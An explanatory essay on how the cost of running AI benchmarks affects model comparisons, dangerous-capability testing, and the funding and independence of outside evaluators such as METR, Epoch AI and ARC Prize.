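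Waiting also doesn't make it much cheaper to test the same model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data where a company changed the price of an existing proprietary model. Zhu estimates that the price of a given model falls by only about 10% per year. Most of the savings come from switching to a newer model, which an evaluator can't do when repeating an old test on the same model. Evaluators can still save money by replacing other parts of the evaluation, such as the judge model, as long as the cheaper judge is accurate enough.

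Rising costs also make higher scores harder to interpret. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant, scores improved only about half as fast on GPQA Diamond and about 15% more slowly on the AIME practice problems. A chart that shows only the best score each year therefore combines the effects of better models and higher spending, and the share due to spending differs between benchmarks.

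A fixed dollar budget controls for higher spending but not for lower prices. If the 13-fold trend applied to unsolved mathematics problems, $300 would buy as much in September 2027 as $3,900 did a year earlier, and the solution to problem 571, which cost $617, would cost about $47. Nobody has tested whether the trend holds for such hard problems. If a later model solves more of them for $300, that may be partly because the same money buys longer reasoning.

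## Comparing models that think for different lengths of time

A model that thinks longer than its competitor usually has an advantage, but it also costs more. To account for this, evaluators can give all models the same budget, compare the cost of reaching the same score, plot score against cost, or combine score and cost into a single number. These methods can rank the same models differently.

### Three models at three budgets

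Suppose an evaluator tests three models on the same tasks, with one attempt per task. Each model uses its whole budget on every task, all of it for output tokens. A million output tokens cost $1 for model A, $10 for B and $100 for C.

| Budget per task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | **40%** | 20% | 5% |
| $1 | 50% | **60%** | 45% |
| $10 | 52% | 70% | **85%** |

When the models have equal budgets, model A wins at 10 cents, model B at $1 and model C at $10. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős compares models this way, with a budget of $300 per problem. The result is easy to understand, but it applies only to the chosen budget.

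The ranking also depends on the budget's unit. A budget of 100,000 tokens costs 10 cents for A, $1 for B and $10 for C. With that budget, A scores 40%, B 60% and C 85%, but the evaluator spends 100 times as much on C as on A. A token budget therefore favors models with expensive tokens. Equal effort settings don't guarantee equal spending either. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra cost less at max effort than with no reasoning.

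An equal-score comparison shows the cheapest way to reach a given score. In the next table, costs between the tested budgets are estimates based on the assumption that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

| Score to reach | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | **$0.10** | $0.32 | $0.75 |
| 50% | $1.00 | **$0.56** | $1.33 |
| 70% | Not reached | $10.00 | **$4.22** |

The winner again depends on the target score the evaluator chooses. The estimated cost of reaching a target is also very uncertain where a model's score has almost stopped rising. If A had scored 48% at $1 instead of 50%, a difference well within the margin of error of most benchmarks, its estimated cost of reaching 50% would be $3.16 instead of $1.00.

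A cost–score frontier shows all the budgets at once. Three of the nine results are on it: A at 10 cents, B at $1 and C at $10. Someone who cares only about score and cost has no reason to choose any of the other six. B at $10, for example, costs as much as C and scores 15 points lower. But the frontier doesn't rank the three remaining results, which Zellinger and Thomson consider its main weakness.

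### Cost-of-pass

One way to get a single ranking is to divide cost by success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define this measure for one model on one problem:

cost-of-pass = expected cost of one attempt ÷ probability that an attempt succeeds

If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 25% of the time, a success takes four attempts on average, so the cost-of-pass is $8. If the model never succeeds, the cost-of-pass is infinite.

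The formula assumes that the user can recognize a correct answer and so knows when to stop. It also assumes that attempts are independent, so each has the same chance of success regardless of earlier failures. It gives only an average. A model with a 10% chance of success needs ten attempts on average, but a user who pays for exactly ten has a 35% chance of getting no correct answer.

For a whole benchmark, the closest equivalent is cost per solved task. In the invented dataset, this cost is lowest for all three models at the smallest budget: $0.25 for A, $0.50 for B and $2.00 for C. A therefore ranks first, even though it fails 60% of the tasks.

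The order changes if checking answers costs money. At $2 per check, the lowest cost per solved task is $5.00 for B, $5.25 for A and $6.67 for C. B and C now do best with the $1 budget, because they fail less often with it, which leaves fewer answers to check. Erol and colleagues leave checking out of their main results but note that users can add its cost to the cost of an attempt.

Cost per solved task can differ greatly from the average cost-of-pass. Suppose each attempt costs $1 and a model has a 90% chance of solving one problem and a 10% chance of solving another. On average, half its attempts succeed, so it costs $2 per solved task. But its cost-of-pass is $1.11 on the first problem and $10 on the second, an average of $5.56.

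Zellinger and Thomson criticize cost-of-pass for a related reason. A model with 50% accuracy doesn't necessarily solve a given question in two attempts on average, because it may fail the same question every time. This is a good argument against dividing cost by a benchmark score, but a weaker one against the formula itself, because Erol and colleagues estimate the chance of success separately for each problem. However, they use only eight attempts per problem. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem would fail all eight about 66% of the time and appear unable to solve it.

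### What cost-of-pass showed in 2025

To avoid infinite values, Erol and colleagues assume that a human expert can always solve the problem for a fee. For each problem, they take the lower of the model's cost-of-pass and the expert's fee. The table gives the averages for five of the ten models they tested, all released between May 2024 and January 2025.

| Model | Two-digit addition | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
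|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | **$0.00005** | $18.58 | $15.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $0.0007 | $10.43 | $8.67 |
| GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $14.07 | $14.01 |
| o1 | $0.019 | **$8.07** | $2.85 |
| o3-mini | $0.0011 | $8.18 | **$2.03** |

Small models were the most economical for simple arithmetic, which nearly every model got right. Reasoning models were the most economical for competition mathematics, even though o1's output tokens cost six times as much as GPT-4o's. The paper also concludes that large models without reasoning training were best for tasks that require knowledge, but the evidence for this is mixed. GPT-4o did best on BBQ, a test of social bias, while the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini did best on GPQA Diamond.

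Most of the money in the last column goes to the human expert. Each o3-mini attempt at an AIME problem cost about 2 cents, and 77% of attempts succeeded, so the model accounts for only a few cents of the $2.03. The rest must be the expert's fee for problems that o3-mini failed in all eight attempts.

The assumed wage can therefore change the ranking. With American wages, o1 beats the smaller o1-mini on AIME, with a cost of $2.85 versus $4.80, but with Indian wages o1-mini is slightly ahead, at $1.19 versus $1.29 for o1. When the expert is cheaper, a failure costs less, which helps cheap models that fail more often.

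Erol and colleagues also measured how fast the lowest available cost fell between May 2024 and February 2025. They fitted a curve that falls toward a fixed minimum. The cost above that minimum halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME.

Majority voting uses extra computation by having a model answer the same question several times and taking the most common answer. With three or four votes, it didn't lower the cost on any of the six datasets. Having the model first estimate how many tokens it needed cut the cost by 67% on grade-school mathematics and 50% on GPQA Diamond. These tests didn't include reasoning models, so the results may not apply to them.

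On multiple-choice tests, cost-of-pass can also favor a useless model. Erol and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer GPQA Diamond at random. Its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, far below o1's $8.07, because each guess costs almost nothing and has a one-in-four chance of being right. But a user wouldn't know which guess was right. Erol and colleagues suggest excluding such models, requiring several correct answers in a row, or penalizing wrong answers.

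### Putting a price on mistakes and delay

Zellinger and Thomson charge for wrong answers and for waiting time. Their measure adds up everything that one question costs the user:

total cost = token cost + price of delay × waiting time + price of error × E

E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The price of error is what the user would pay to avoid one mistake, and the price of delay is what they would pay to get the answer one second sooner. If a system can decline to answer, the user also sets a price for declining. The best model has the lowest average total cost.

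The next table applies this to the invented dataset, with no charge for waiting. Each model uses whichever budget gives it the lowest total.

| Price of a mistake | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | **$0.70** | $0.90 | $1.05 |
| $10 | $6.00 | **$5.00** | $6.50 |
| $100 | $51.00 | $40.00 | **$25.00** |

B at $1 costs 90 cents more than A at 10 cents, and its error rate is 20 percentage points lower. B is therefore the better choice once a mistake costs more than $0.90 ÷ 0.20 = $4.50. By the same calculation, C at $10 is a better choice than B once a mistake costs more than $36.

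Including the cost of waiting can reverse the result. Suppose B and C both take 2 minutes with the $1 budget and 20 minutes with the $10 budget, and each minute of waiting costs $1. If a mistake costs $100, B's total is now $43 and C's is $45. C's total is lower only if a mistake costs more than $108.

The model with the lowest cost per solved task also has the lowest total cost if each mistake costs that same amount, which is 25 cents in the example. Someone who ranks models by cost per solved task is therefore treating mistakes as very cheap.

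Zellinger and Thomson tested three reasoning models and three non-reasoning models on 500 of the hardest questions from the MATH benchmark. The reasoning models made far fewer mistakes but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. The paper's summary concludes that they are worth using when a mistake costs more than one cent. The detailed results, which average the models of each type, put this threshold at 20 cents. Both thresholds are low, since a mistake that makes a worker spend five minutes redoing the task costs more than 20 cents at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

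When waiting time is valued at $10 a minute, the threshold in the detailed results is $100, ten times the figure in the summary. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people who automate valuable work should usually choose the most powerful model. This doesn't hold for tasks where mistakes cost little or users need fast answers, such as search on a shopping site.

The price of error is often hard to estimate. For a medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson start with an average malpractice payment of about $500,000. They estimate that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, that two thirds of lawsuits involve a real error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong:

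$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100) ≈ $333

Elsewhere in the same section, Zellinger and Thomson put the price at about $1,000. Both figures count only payments from lawsuits, so a hospital that also counted harm to patients would set a much higher price. An exact figure may not be necessary, because C wins the invented comparison at $333, $1,000 and any higher price. They recommend trying a range of prices, because the same model often wins across much of it.

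### Artificial Analysis's cost per task

Organizations that publish leaderboards don't know what a mistake costs each reader. Artificial Analysis therefore reports score and cost separately and plots its Intelligence Index against a measure called cost per task. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced this measure in June, it described it as the total cost of the index divided by the number of tasks. The current definition from Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmarks' weights in the index, which amounts to:

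cost per task = sum over benchmarks of (weight in the index × average cost of a task)

Suppose a model costs $30 per task on AA-Briefcase, which consists of long business projects, and 5 cents per question on AA-Omniscience, which tests knowledge. Each benchmark has a weight of 15%, so AA-Briefcase adds $4.50 to the weighted cost per task and AA-Omniscience adds less than one cent. In an unweighted average over all 6,252 attempts, AA-Briefcase would add only 44 cents, because it has 91 tasks.

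Each benchmark has the same weight in the cost per task as in the score, so the two can be compared. But because the cost is weighted, an evaluator can't multiply it by the number of attempts to calculate the total bill. Long agent tasks also strongly affect the cost per task. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Opus 5 took about twice as many turns as Grok 4.6 and read about four times as much input, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026).

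These are some of the results for version 5 of the index. The cost of GPT-6.2 Sol is calculated from Artificial Analysis' statement that it was about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's.

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | about $0.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

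GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score at about a seventh of the cost. It scores 22 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort, for about the same cost. At max effort, Opus 5.5 scores one point higher than GPT-6.2 Sol but costs about $9.10 more per task. If the index were a success rate, one point would mean one fewer mistake per 100 tasks, so avoiding each mistake would cost about $910. Opus 5.5 at max effort would then be worth the extra cost only if a mistake cost more than that.

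The index averages scores from different kinds of work, so the best model on the chart may not be the best for a particular job. A programmer, for example, would learn more from Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents, where GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol despite scoring two points higher on the Intelligence Index.

Costs from different versions of the index aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports that GPT-6 Astra at max effort cost $1.67 per task on version 4.1.1. Its *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports a cost of $3.26 by late September. The cost reached $6.24 on version 5. OpenAI hadn't changed the model's price, but Artificial Analysis had added longer and harder tasks.

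Cost per task also leaves out waiting time, which Artificial Analysis reports separately. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.78 and took 6.4 minutes per task, while GPT-5.5 cost $0.99 and took 3.7 minutes. If a user's time is worth $1 a minute, the wait for either model would cost more than three times as much as the tokens.

### Objections to comparing by cost

An average cost can hide a few very expensive tasks. Suppose two models each average $1 per task over 100 tasks. One costs $1 every time, while the other costs 20 cents on 99 tasks and $80.20 on the last. The average is still right for estimating the total bill, but it would mislead someone with only a few tasks or a strict spending limit per task. A $5 limit per task would reduce the second model's average to about 25 cents and its score by at most one point. Publishing the median and highest cost beside the average would reveal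 the difference.

Prices also reflect business decisions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score on the Intelligence Index, and Astra used fewer tokens. But Astra cost more per task because OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI had also recently lowered Sol's price from $5 to $4 per million input tokens and from $30 to $20 per million output tokens, which widened the price gap.

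This is a problem for researchers who want to know whether the technology has become more efficient, but not for users, who have to pay the price whatever the reason for it. Researchers can compare token counts or estimates of computation instead. Artificial Analysis also plots its index against output tokens per task. In November 2026, most of the models on the frontier of that plot were OpenAI's, and Claude Fable 5.2 was the only one from another company. Anthropic and Meta both had models on the frontier for cost.

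Chance can also put a model on the frontier. Suppose ten systems have the same true ability but different costs. Only the cheapest belongs on the frontier, but any system whose measured score happens to beat those of all the cheaper ones will appear there too. With one run each and no ties, the expected number of systems on the frontier is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9

so about two of them would be there only by luck. The published scores of these systems would also tend to be too high.

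A model's place on a real frontier sometimes depends on a tiny difference in score. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) tested 50 models on 100 multiple-choice questions about actuarial science. An open-weight model that cost almost nothing to run scored 97%, one question below the best score. Without that one-question difference, no costlier model would be on the frontier. In August 2026, Grok 4.6 joined Artificial Analysis's frontier because it scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 at the same $0.84 per task. By November, Grok was no longer on that frontier.

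Artificial Analysis reports that four of the nine benchmarks in its Intelligence Index use one attempt per task. Excluding AA-Briefcase, the difference between two models' index scores has a standard error of about three quarters of a point if results vary between attempts as much as in the earlier example (W = 0.10). Chance could therefore easily produce a one-point gap in scores, but not a sevenfold difference in cost.

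Evaluators can check a frontier by repeating the runs or randomly resampling the results many times and counting how often each system stays on it. Erol and colleagues did something similar with 10,000 resamples. The three best models on each dataset stayed the same, except that o1-mini replaced Llama 3.1 405B on GPQA Diamond.

Another objection is that a comparison at low cost hides what someone could achieve by spending more. In the invented dataset, model C is the worst at 10 cents and the best at $10. According to Artificial Analysis, the gap between scores at low and max effort grew when the index moved to version 5, from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A frontier can show the benefit of higher spending only if the evaluator paid for expensive runs.

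### Cost in safety testing

People disagree especially about how much to spend on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Some want to know the highest score a model can reach at any cost, while others want the result to take cost into account.

The argument for the highest score is that a developer must decide whether to release a model without knowing who will use it, and a government or a large criminal group could spend much more than the evaluator did. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, an evaluator who used only the smaller budget would have seriously underestimated at least one model.

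A high cost may also protect people only briefly. Suppose an attack requires $50,000 in tokens. If that cost fell 13-fold per year, as Roodman and Bye found for ordinary benchmarks, it would be about $3,800 after one year and $300 after two. If it fell fivefold per year, it would be $10,000 after one year and $2,000 after two. Nobody has shown that either rate applies to dangerous capabilities. Attackers may also pay less than the list price, for example by using stolen accounts.

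Including cost is useful because cost affects how many people can use a capability and how often. Few groups can afford a successful attack that costs $1 million, but almost anyone can afford one that costs $10 and repeat it thousands of times. A model's highest score doesn't distinguish between these situations, and it can be impossible to establish because a larger budget might raise it further. Cost also allows a comparison with what attackers can already do. If hiring a human expert for the same attack costs $5,000, a model that needs $50,000 adds less to the danger, although it may still add some because the expert might refuse.

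Taking cost into account can make a model look more dangerous as well as less. Suppose a model succeeds at a particular attack in only 1% of attempts, but each attempt costs $10. The expected cost of a success is $1,000, and an attacker with $5,000 could make 500 attempts and have a 99% chance of at least one success.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can keep trying. In a test, a failed attempt costs only tokens, but on a real network it might alert the defenders. If each failure cost the attacker $10,000 in lost access and equipment, the expected cost of a success would be

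($10 + 0.99 × $10,000) ÷ 0.01 = $991,000

The danger therefore depends on how well the target can detect and respond to failed attacks, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure.

The two approaches answer different questions:

| Question | Result that answers it |
|---|---|
| Can the model do this at all? | The highest score, at a budget where the score has stopped rising |
| Could someone with $10,000 do it? | The chance of at least one success for $10,000 |
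| How often could they do it? | The cost per success, including failures |
| How soon could more people do it? | The change in that cost from one model to the next |

When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, the first question matters most, especially if they plan to publish the weights, which can't be withdrawn. Cost is more useful for judging how quickly defenders need to prepare and which attackers to expect.

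An evaluator who can afford only one set of tests should usually choose the high budget, because they can use the score curve from those tests to estimate how the model would have scored with less, but can't use a low-budget test to determine how it would have scored with more.

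## Who can afford independent testing

Testing a model with a large budget is expensive, and testing it before release also requires the developer's permission. AI companies and a few nonprofits and government institutes can pay for any of the tests described so far. Most university groups can afford single runs but not the repeated runs that make a comparison reliable. Even well-funded evaluators often rely on the companies they test for free credits or early access.

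### Bills and budgets

Granted AI's *$195 Billion in One Month* uses a $500,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation as an example of an academic budget. Over three years, such a grant could pay for a postdoctoral researcher, a piece of equipment, travel and supplies. AI researchers also use such grants to buy computing at retail prices.

Nonprofit evaluators have more money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026. METR is a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. It spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to its tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The table compares these three amounts with the cost of some tests in earlier sections.

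| Test | Cost | Share of the $500,000 grant | Share of Epoch AI's computing grant | Share of METR's 2024 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, one agent | $9,500 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort | at least $16,660 | 3.3% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| PaperBench, six agents, three runs each | $171,000 | 34% | 29% | 2.1% |
| HAL study with eight attempts per task | $320,000 | 64% | 53% | 3.9% |
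| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, all 12 runs | $358,500 | 72% | 60% | 4.4% |

The university group can afford less testing than the table suggests, because its grant also has to pay for people. If salaries and other expenses take $400,000, the remaining $100,000 buys ten PaperBench runs in three years. OpenAI offers a cheaper version of PaperBench because many groups can't afford the full one. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, this version costs about $4,200 per agent, but it doesn't run the agent's code, so it can't show whether the replication works.

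Donors have given the nonprofits much more since 2024. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than five times METR's 2024 revenue. Epoch AI received $22.7 million in October 2026. Both amounts may have to last several years.

Both money and hiring limit independent testing. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has described hiring as the main constraint on its work, partly because AI companies pay so much. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a METR statement that it and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced". They struggle to carry out all the evaluations that companies and governments ask for.

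*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* also counts government AI safety institutes among the groups limited by money before technical ability. This doesn't seem to apply to the UK's AISI. If all six models in its experiment on token budgets had used their full allowance, the bill would have been about $470,000 at Claude Opus 5.5's prices, nearly as much as the university grant. The actual bill was lower, but few academic groups could have risked the larger one.

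AISI also donates to METR. The EU AI Office, which oversees the most capable AI models under EU law, pays METR for technical help with assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Epoch AI also lists technical consultations for the office in 2026. A government body can therefore use expertise its own staff lack.

### Grants and donations

A grant lets an evaluator test a model without taking money from its developer, but the evaluator may come to depend on the donor instead. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, accounts for about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations for which Epoch AI publishes amounts. The list leaves out donations below $70,000 and income from paid work, so Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's total income is somewhat lower, but it still provides most of the donated income.

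Donors can also affect an evaluator's reputation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties are a bigger concern for judgments that outsiders can't recalculate, such as which risks to study or how serious a finding is. They don't make a benchmark score wrong, and anyone with the logs can check the score.

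METR has a wider range of donors, including foundations, individuals and AISI. It doesn't accept donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. This rule is stricter than the earlier one Barnes described, under which METR was open to donations from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. She gave the earlier rule as an example of why METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives".

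### Free credits from AI companies

METR doesn't take money from AI companies, but it acknowledges using "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. These tokens can be worth as much as a large grant. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys and used it for three weeks. METR (2026) estimates that the attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had provided for free, which is as much as Epoch AI's entire computing grant.

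METR didn't notice the theft sooner partly because its own tests also use huge numbers of tokens. It wasn't paying for them, so it had no budget to run out of, and it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. It has since added spending alerts where possible. Any evaluator with free credits should do the same, because a faulty harness could waste them too.

Free credits make expensive tests possible, but they give the company some power over the evaluator. A company that dislikes a report can stop providing credits, and an evaluator who expects this may write more cautiously. Credits can also unintentionally make a comparison unfair. If company A donates credits and company B doesn't, the evaluator might run A's model five times at max effort and B's model once at medium. A's model would then use more computation, and its score would be more precise.

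ARC Prize discloses the credits and donations it receives from AI companies. Its policy gives sponsors no control over what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company, such as shares or a job offer, take no part in decisions about testing its models. Three academics review the policy, but not every result. Disclosure lets readers know about a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. For a fair comparison, the evaluator also has to give every model the same number of runs and the same budget rules, regardless of who donated.

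A company could reduce its influence over an evaluator by committing credits for a fixed period before it sees any results. The evaluator could then publish a critical report without losing the credits for its next test.

### Early access

Independent testers need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, however much money they have. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies also gave METR non-public information, such as how they used the models internally.

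In exchange, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR states that the companies had no editorial control over the report. METR could therefore reach a conclusion the companies disliked, but readers might not see all the evidence for it. Nobody outside a company can repeat a test on a model that the company never releases, even with an unlimited budget.

A developer could also use early access to delay bad news. To limit this, ARC Prize publishes its results for an unreleased model no later than 30 days after the model's public release, and sponsors can't impose a longer wait. The deadline doesn't help when the testing period is too short, as it was for Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3.

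### Paid work, public money and reimbursement

Some evaluators charge AI companies for their work. Epoch AI lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, and several projects for OpenAI, including developing FrontierMath. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and uses the profits mainly to subsidize its public research. Before accepting a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes.

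The company that helped pay for FrontierMath also competes on it, which is a conflict of interest. Epoch AI discloses this work and also tests models from other companies. It invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, so it has a small financial interest in the industry's success.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as in other well-established industries. Apollo Research is an evaluator, so it would benefit. The argument still has some force, because an evaluator who works for free has to find the money elsewhere. But a company can choose whom to hire, and it may choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

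Public money avoids this problem but brings political risks. A new government may cut an institute's budget or want different results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of US agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence.

An evaluator can reimburse developers for part of their testing costs. ARC Prize's verification fund offers up to $2,500 for each new high score it verifies, but only for fully open-source systems. The fund helps small teams compete without making ARC Prize dependent on anyone. The maximum payment covers a quarter of a run at ARC Prize's $10,000 limit, but would cover only 14% of a run as expensive as GPT-6 Astra's cheapest on ARC-AGI-3.

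### Cottier's argument for paying early

The researcher Ben Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, gives a reason to pay for expensive tests even when few people could afford to use a model that way. The argument has four steps:

1. Reasoning models perform better when people spend more on running them, so a new capability may first appear only at a high cost.
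2. The price of a given level of performance then falls quickly. Cottier uses Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 9- to 900-fold per year.
3. Many more people can therefore use the capability soon after it first appears.
4. Testing new models thoroughly and on time may cost millions of dollars per year, but without such tests it is hard to see what will soon be cheap.

The benefit of paying early is the time between the expensive test and widespread use. If the price falls at a steady rate, this is

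warning time in years = log(cost now ÷ cost at which use becomes widespread) ÷ log(yearly fall)

Suppose a capability costs $10,000 per use today and many people will use it once it costs $100. A thorough test costs $200,000 now, but an evaluator could wait until prices have fallen tenfold and pay $20,000.

| Yearly fall in price | Warning if tested now | Warning after waiting for a tenfold fall |
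|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 34 months | 17 months |
| 13-fold | 22 months | 11 months |
| 900-fold | 8 months | 4 months |

In this example, waiting saves $180,000 and halves the warning time. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what people could do with the extra months of warning. If the capability is finding software flaws, they could use the time to fix them, but they probably lose little by waiting if it is solving competition mathematics.

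Waiting for lower prices also means that an evaluator will always be behind. The price of an existing model barely changes, so the evaluator will end up testing a newer, cheaper model instead. By then, companies will have released stronger models that are again too expensive.

Testing the o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1 gave early warning that AI could solve the benchmark's visual puzzles. The preview's best result cost an estimated $456,000 for 100 tasks, and GPT-5.2 Pro beat it a year later for about $1,200. But this is a single case, and it doesn't involve a dangerous capability. Expensive tests can also find nothing new, as AISI's did on HealthBench.

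Another reply to Cottier is that a few million dollars is very little for a government or an AI company, which is true. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* uses $50 million to $100 million as the cost of training a leading model, so $5 million a year for testing would be 5% to 10% of one training run. But it would have been 61% of METR's total spending in 2024.

But this reply supports Cottier's conclusion, since it shows that someone can afford the tests, though it doesn't show who will pay for them. A company has to publish results that may hurt its sales, while much of the benefit goes to other people, so governments and donors have a good reason to contribute. Donors have done so since Cottier's talk, and METR and Epoch AI can now plan for tests that cost millions. Staff and access may be harder for them to get than money.

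### When outsiders can't repeat a score

If outsiders can't repeat a company's test, they have to take its score on trust. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* warned in 2025 that fewer groups would be able to confirm or challenge developers' results as testing became more expensive.

Independent tests sometimes produce different scores from the developer's. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, a difference of about 20 of the 198 questions. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, but it couldn't identify which ones because organizations often don't publish the instructions they give the model or its temperature, which controls how much its answers vary.

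The low cost of the test made it easy to run 16 times, though budget wasn't the problem in this case. Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all seven of Artificial Analysis's early benchmarks cost $81. Sixteen runs of the current Intelligence Index with Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort would cost at least $267,000. An outsider with only one run would find it harder to tell a real disagreement from chance.

A smaller budget alone can also change the result. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, one model's time horizon was 40 minutes with the smaller token budget and four hours with the larger one. If an outside group could afford only the smaller budget and the developer used the larger one, readers might think the developer was exaggerating, although both measurements were correct.

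The released o3 scored far lower on ARC-AGI-1 than the preview did. It was a different model and also had less computation, so the scores don't show how much of the difference was due to computation.

An outsider with less money can still check part of an expensive result if the developer publishes enough detail. Suppose a company spends $100 per task on a benchmark of 200 tasks and reports a score of 60%. Repeating the whole test would cost $20,000. There are two cheaper ways to check it:

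| Check | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 tasks with a budget of $10 each | $2,000 | Whether the company's score at $10 per task is right |
| 40 random tasks with a budget of $100 each | $4,000 | Whether 60% is plausible, with a standard error of about 7 points |

The cheaper check requires a score curve from the company and does not cover budgets above $10. The other check tests the full budget but could easily miss an error of 10 points. It becomes more precise if the company publishes its result for each task, because the outsider can then compare the two sets of results on the same 40 tasks. Both checks require the outsider to use the same model and harness as the company.

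Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold such details, for example to keep test questions secret. But if they publish only a final score, even an outsider who can afford to repeat the test won't know exactly how it was run.

### Proposals for paying evaluators

Several proposals in 2026 would have outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. They could use the company's computers, so they might not have to pay for tokens. In September, more than 100 researchers and other experts signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The open letter says that AI companies must not own or govern these evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.

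These conditions would allow a company to pay a fixed fee for the evaluation itself. They might exclude an evaluator that also sells consulting services to the company, depending on what counts as "significant". The letter also leaves the problem of free credits unresolved, because a company could provide credits without conditions and still decline to renew them after a critical report.

Hosting evaluators at AI companies would save tokens but require many more people. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments in at least three areas, with detailed public reports at least every three months. If five companies each hosted three evaluators in each of three areas, 45 people would be needed. At $200,000 each, within the range METR paid its best-paid technical staff in 2024, salaries alone would cost $9 million per year. This is more than METR's total spending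 in 2024, and evaluation organizations would have to compete with the AI companies to hire these people.

The company also decides how much access to give. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

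The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, proposes that companies pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Because companies wouldn't choose their auditors, an auditor could publish a critical report without worrying that the company would hire someone else next time. The fees would also give new auditors a source of income, so the work wouldn't depend on a few large donors. However, the fees would be optional, so a company that expected a bad result could decline to pay, and the money available for testing would depend on how many companies took part.
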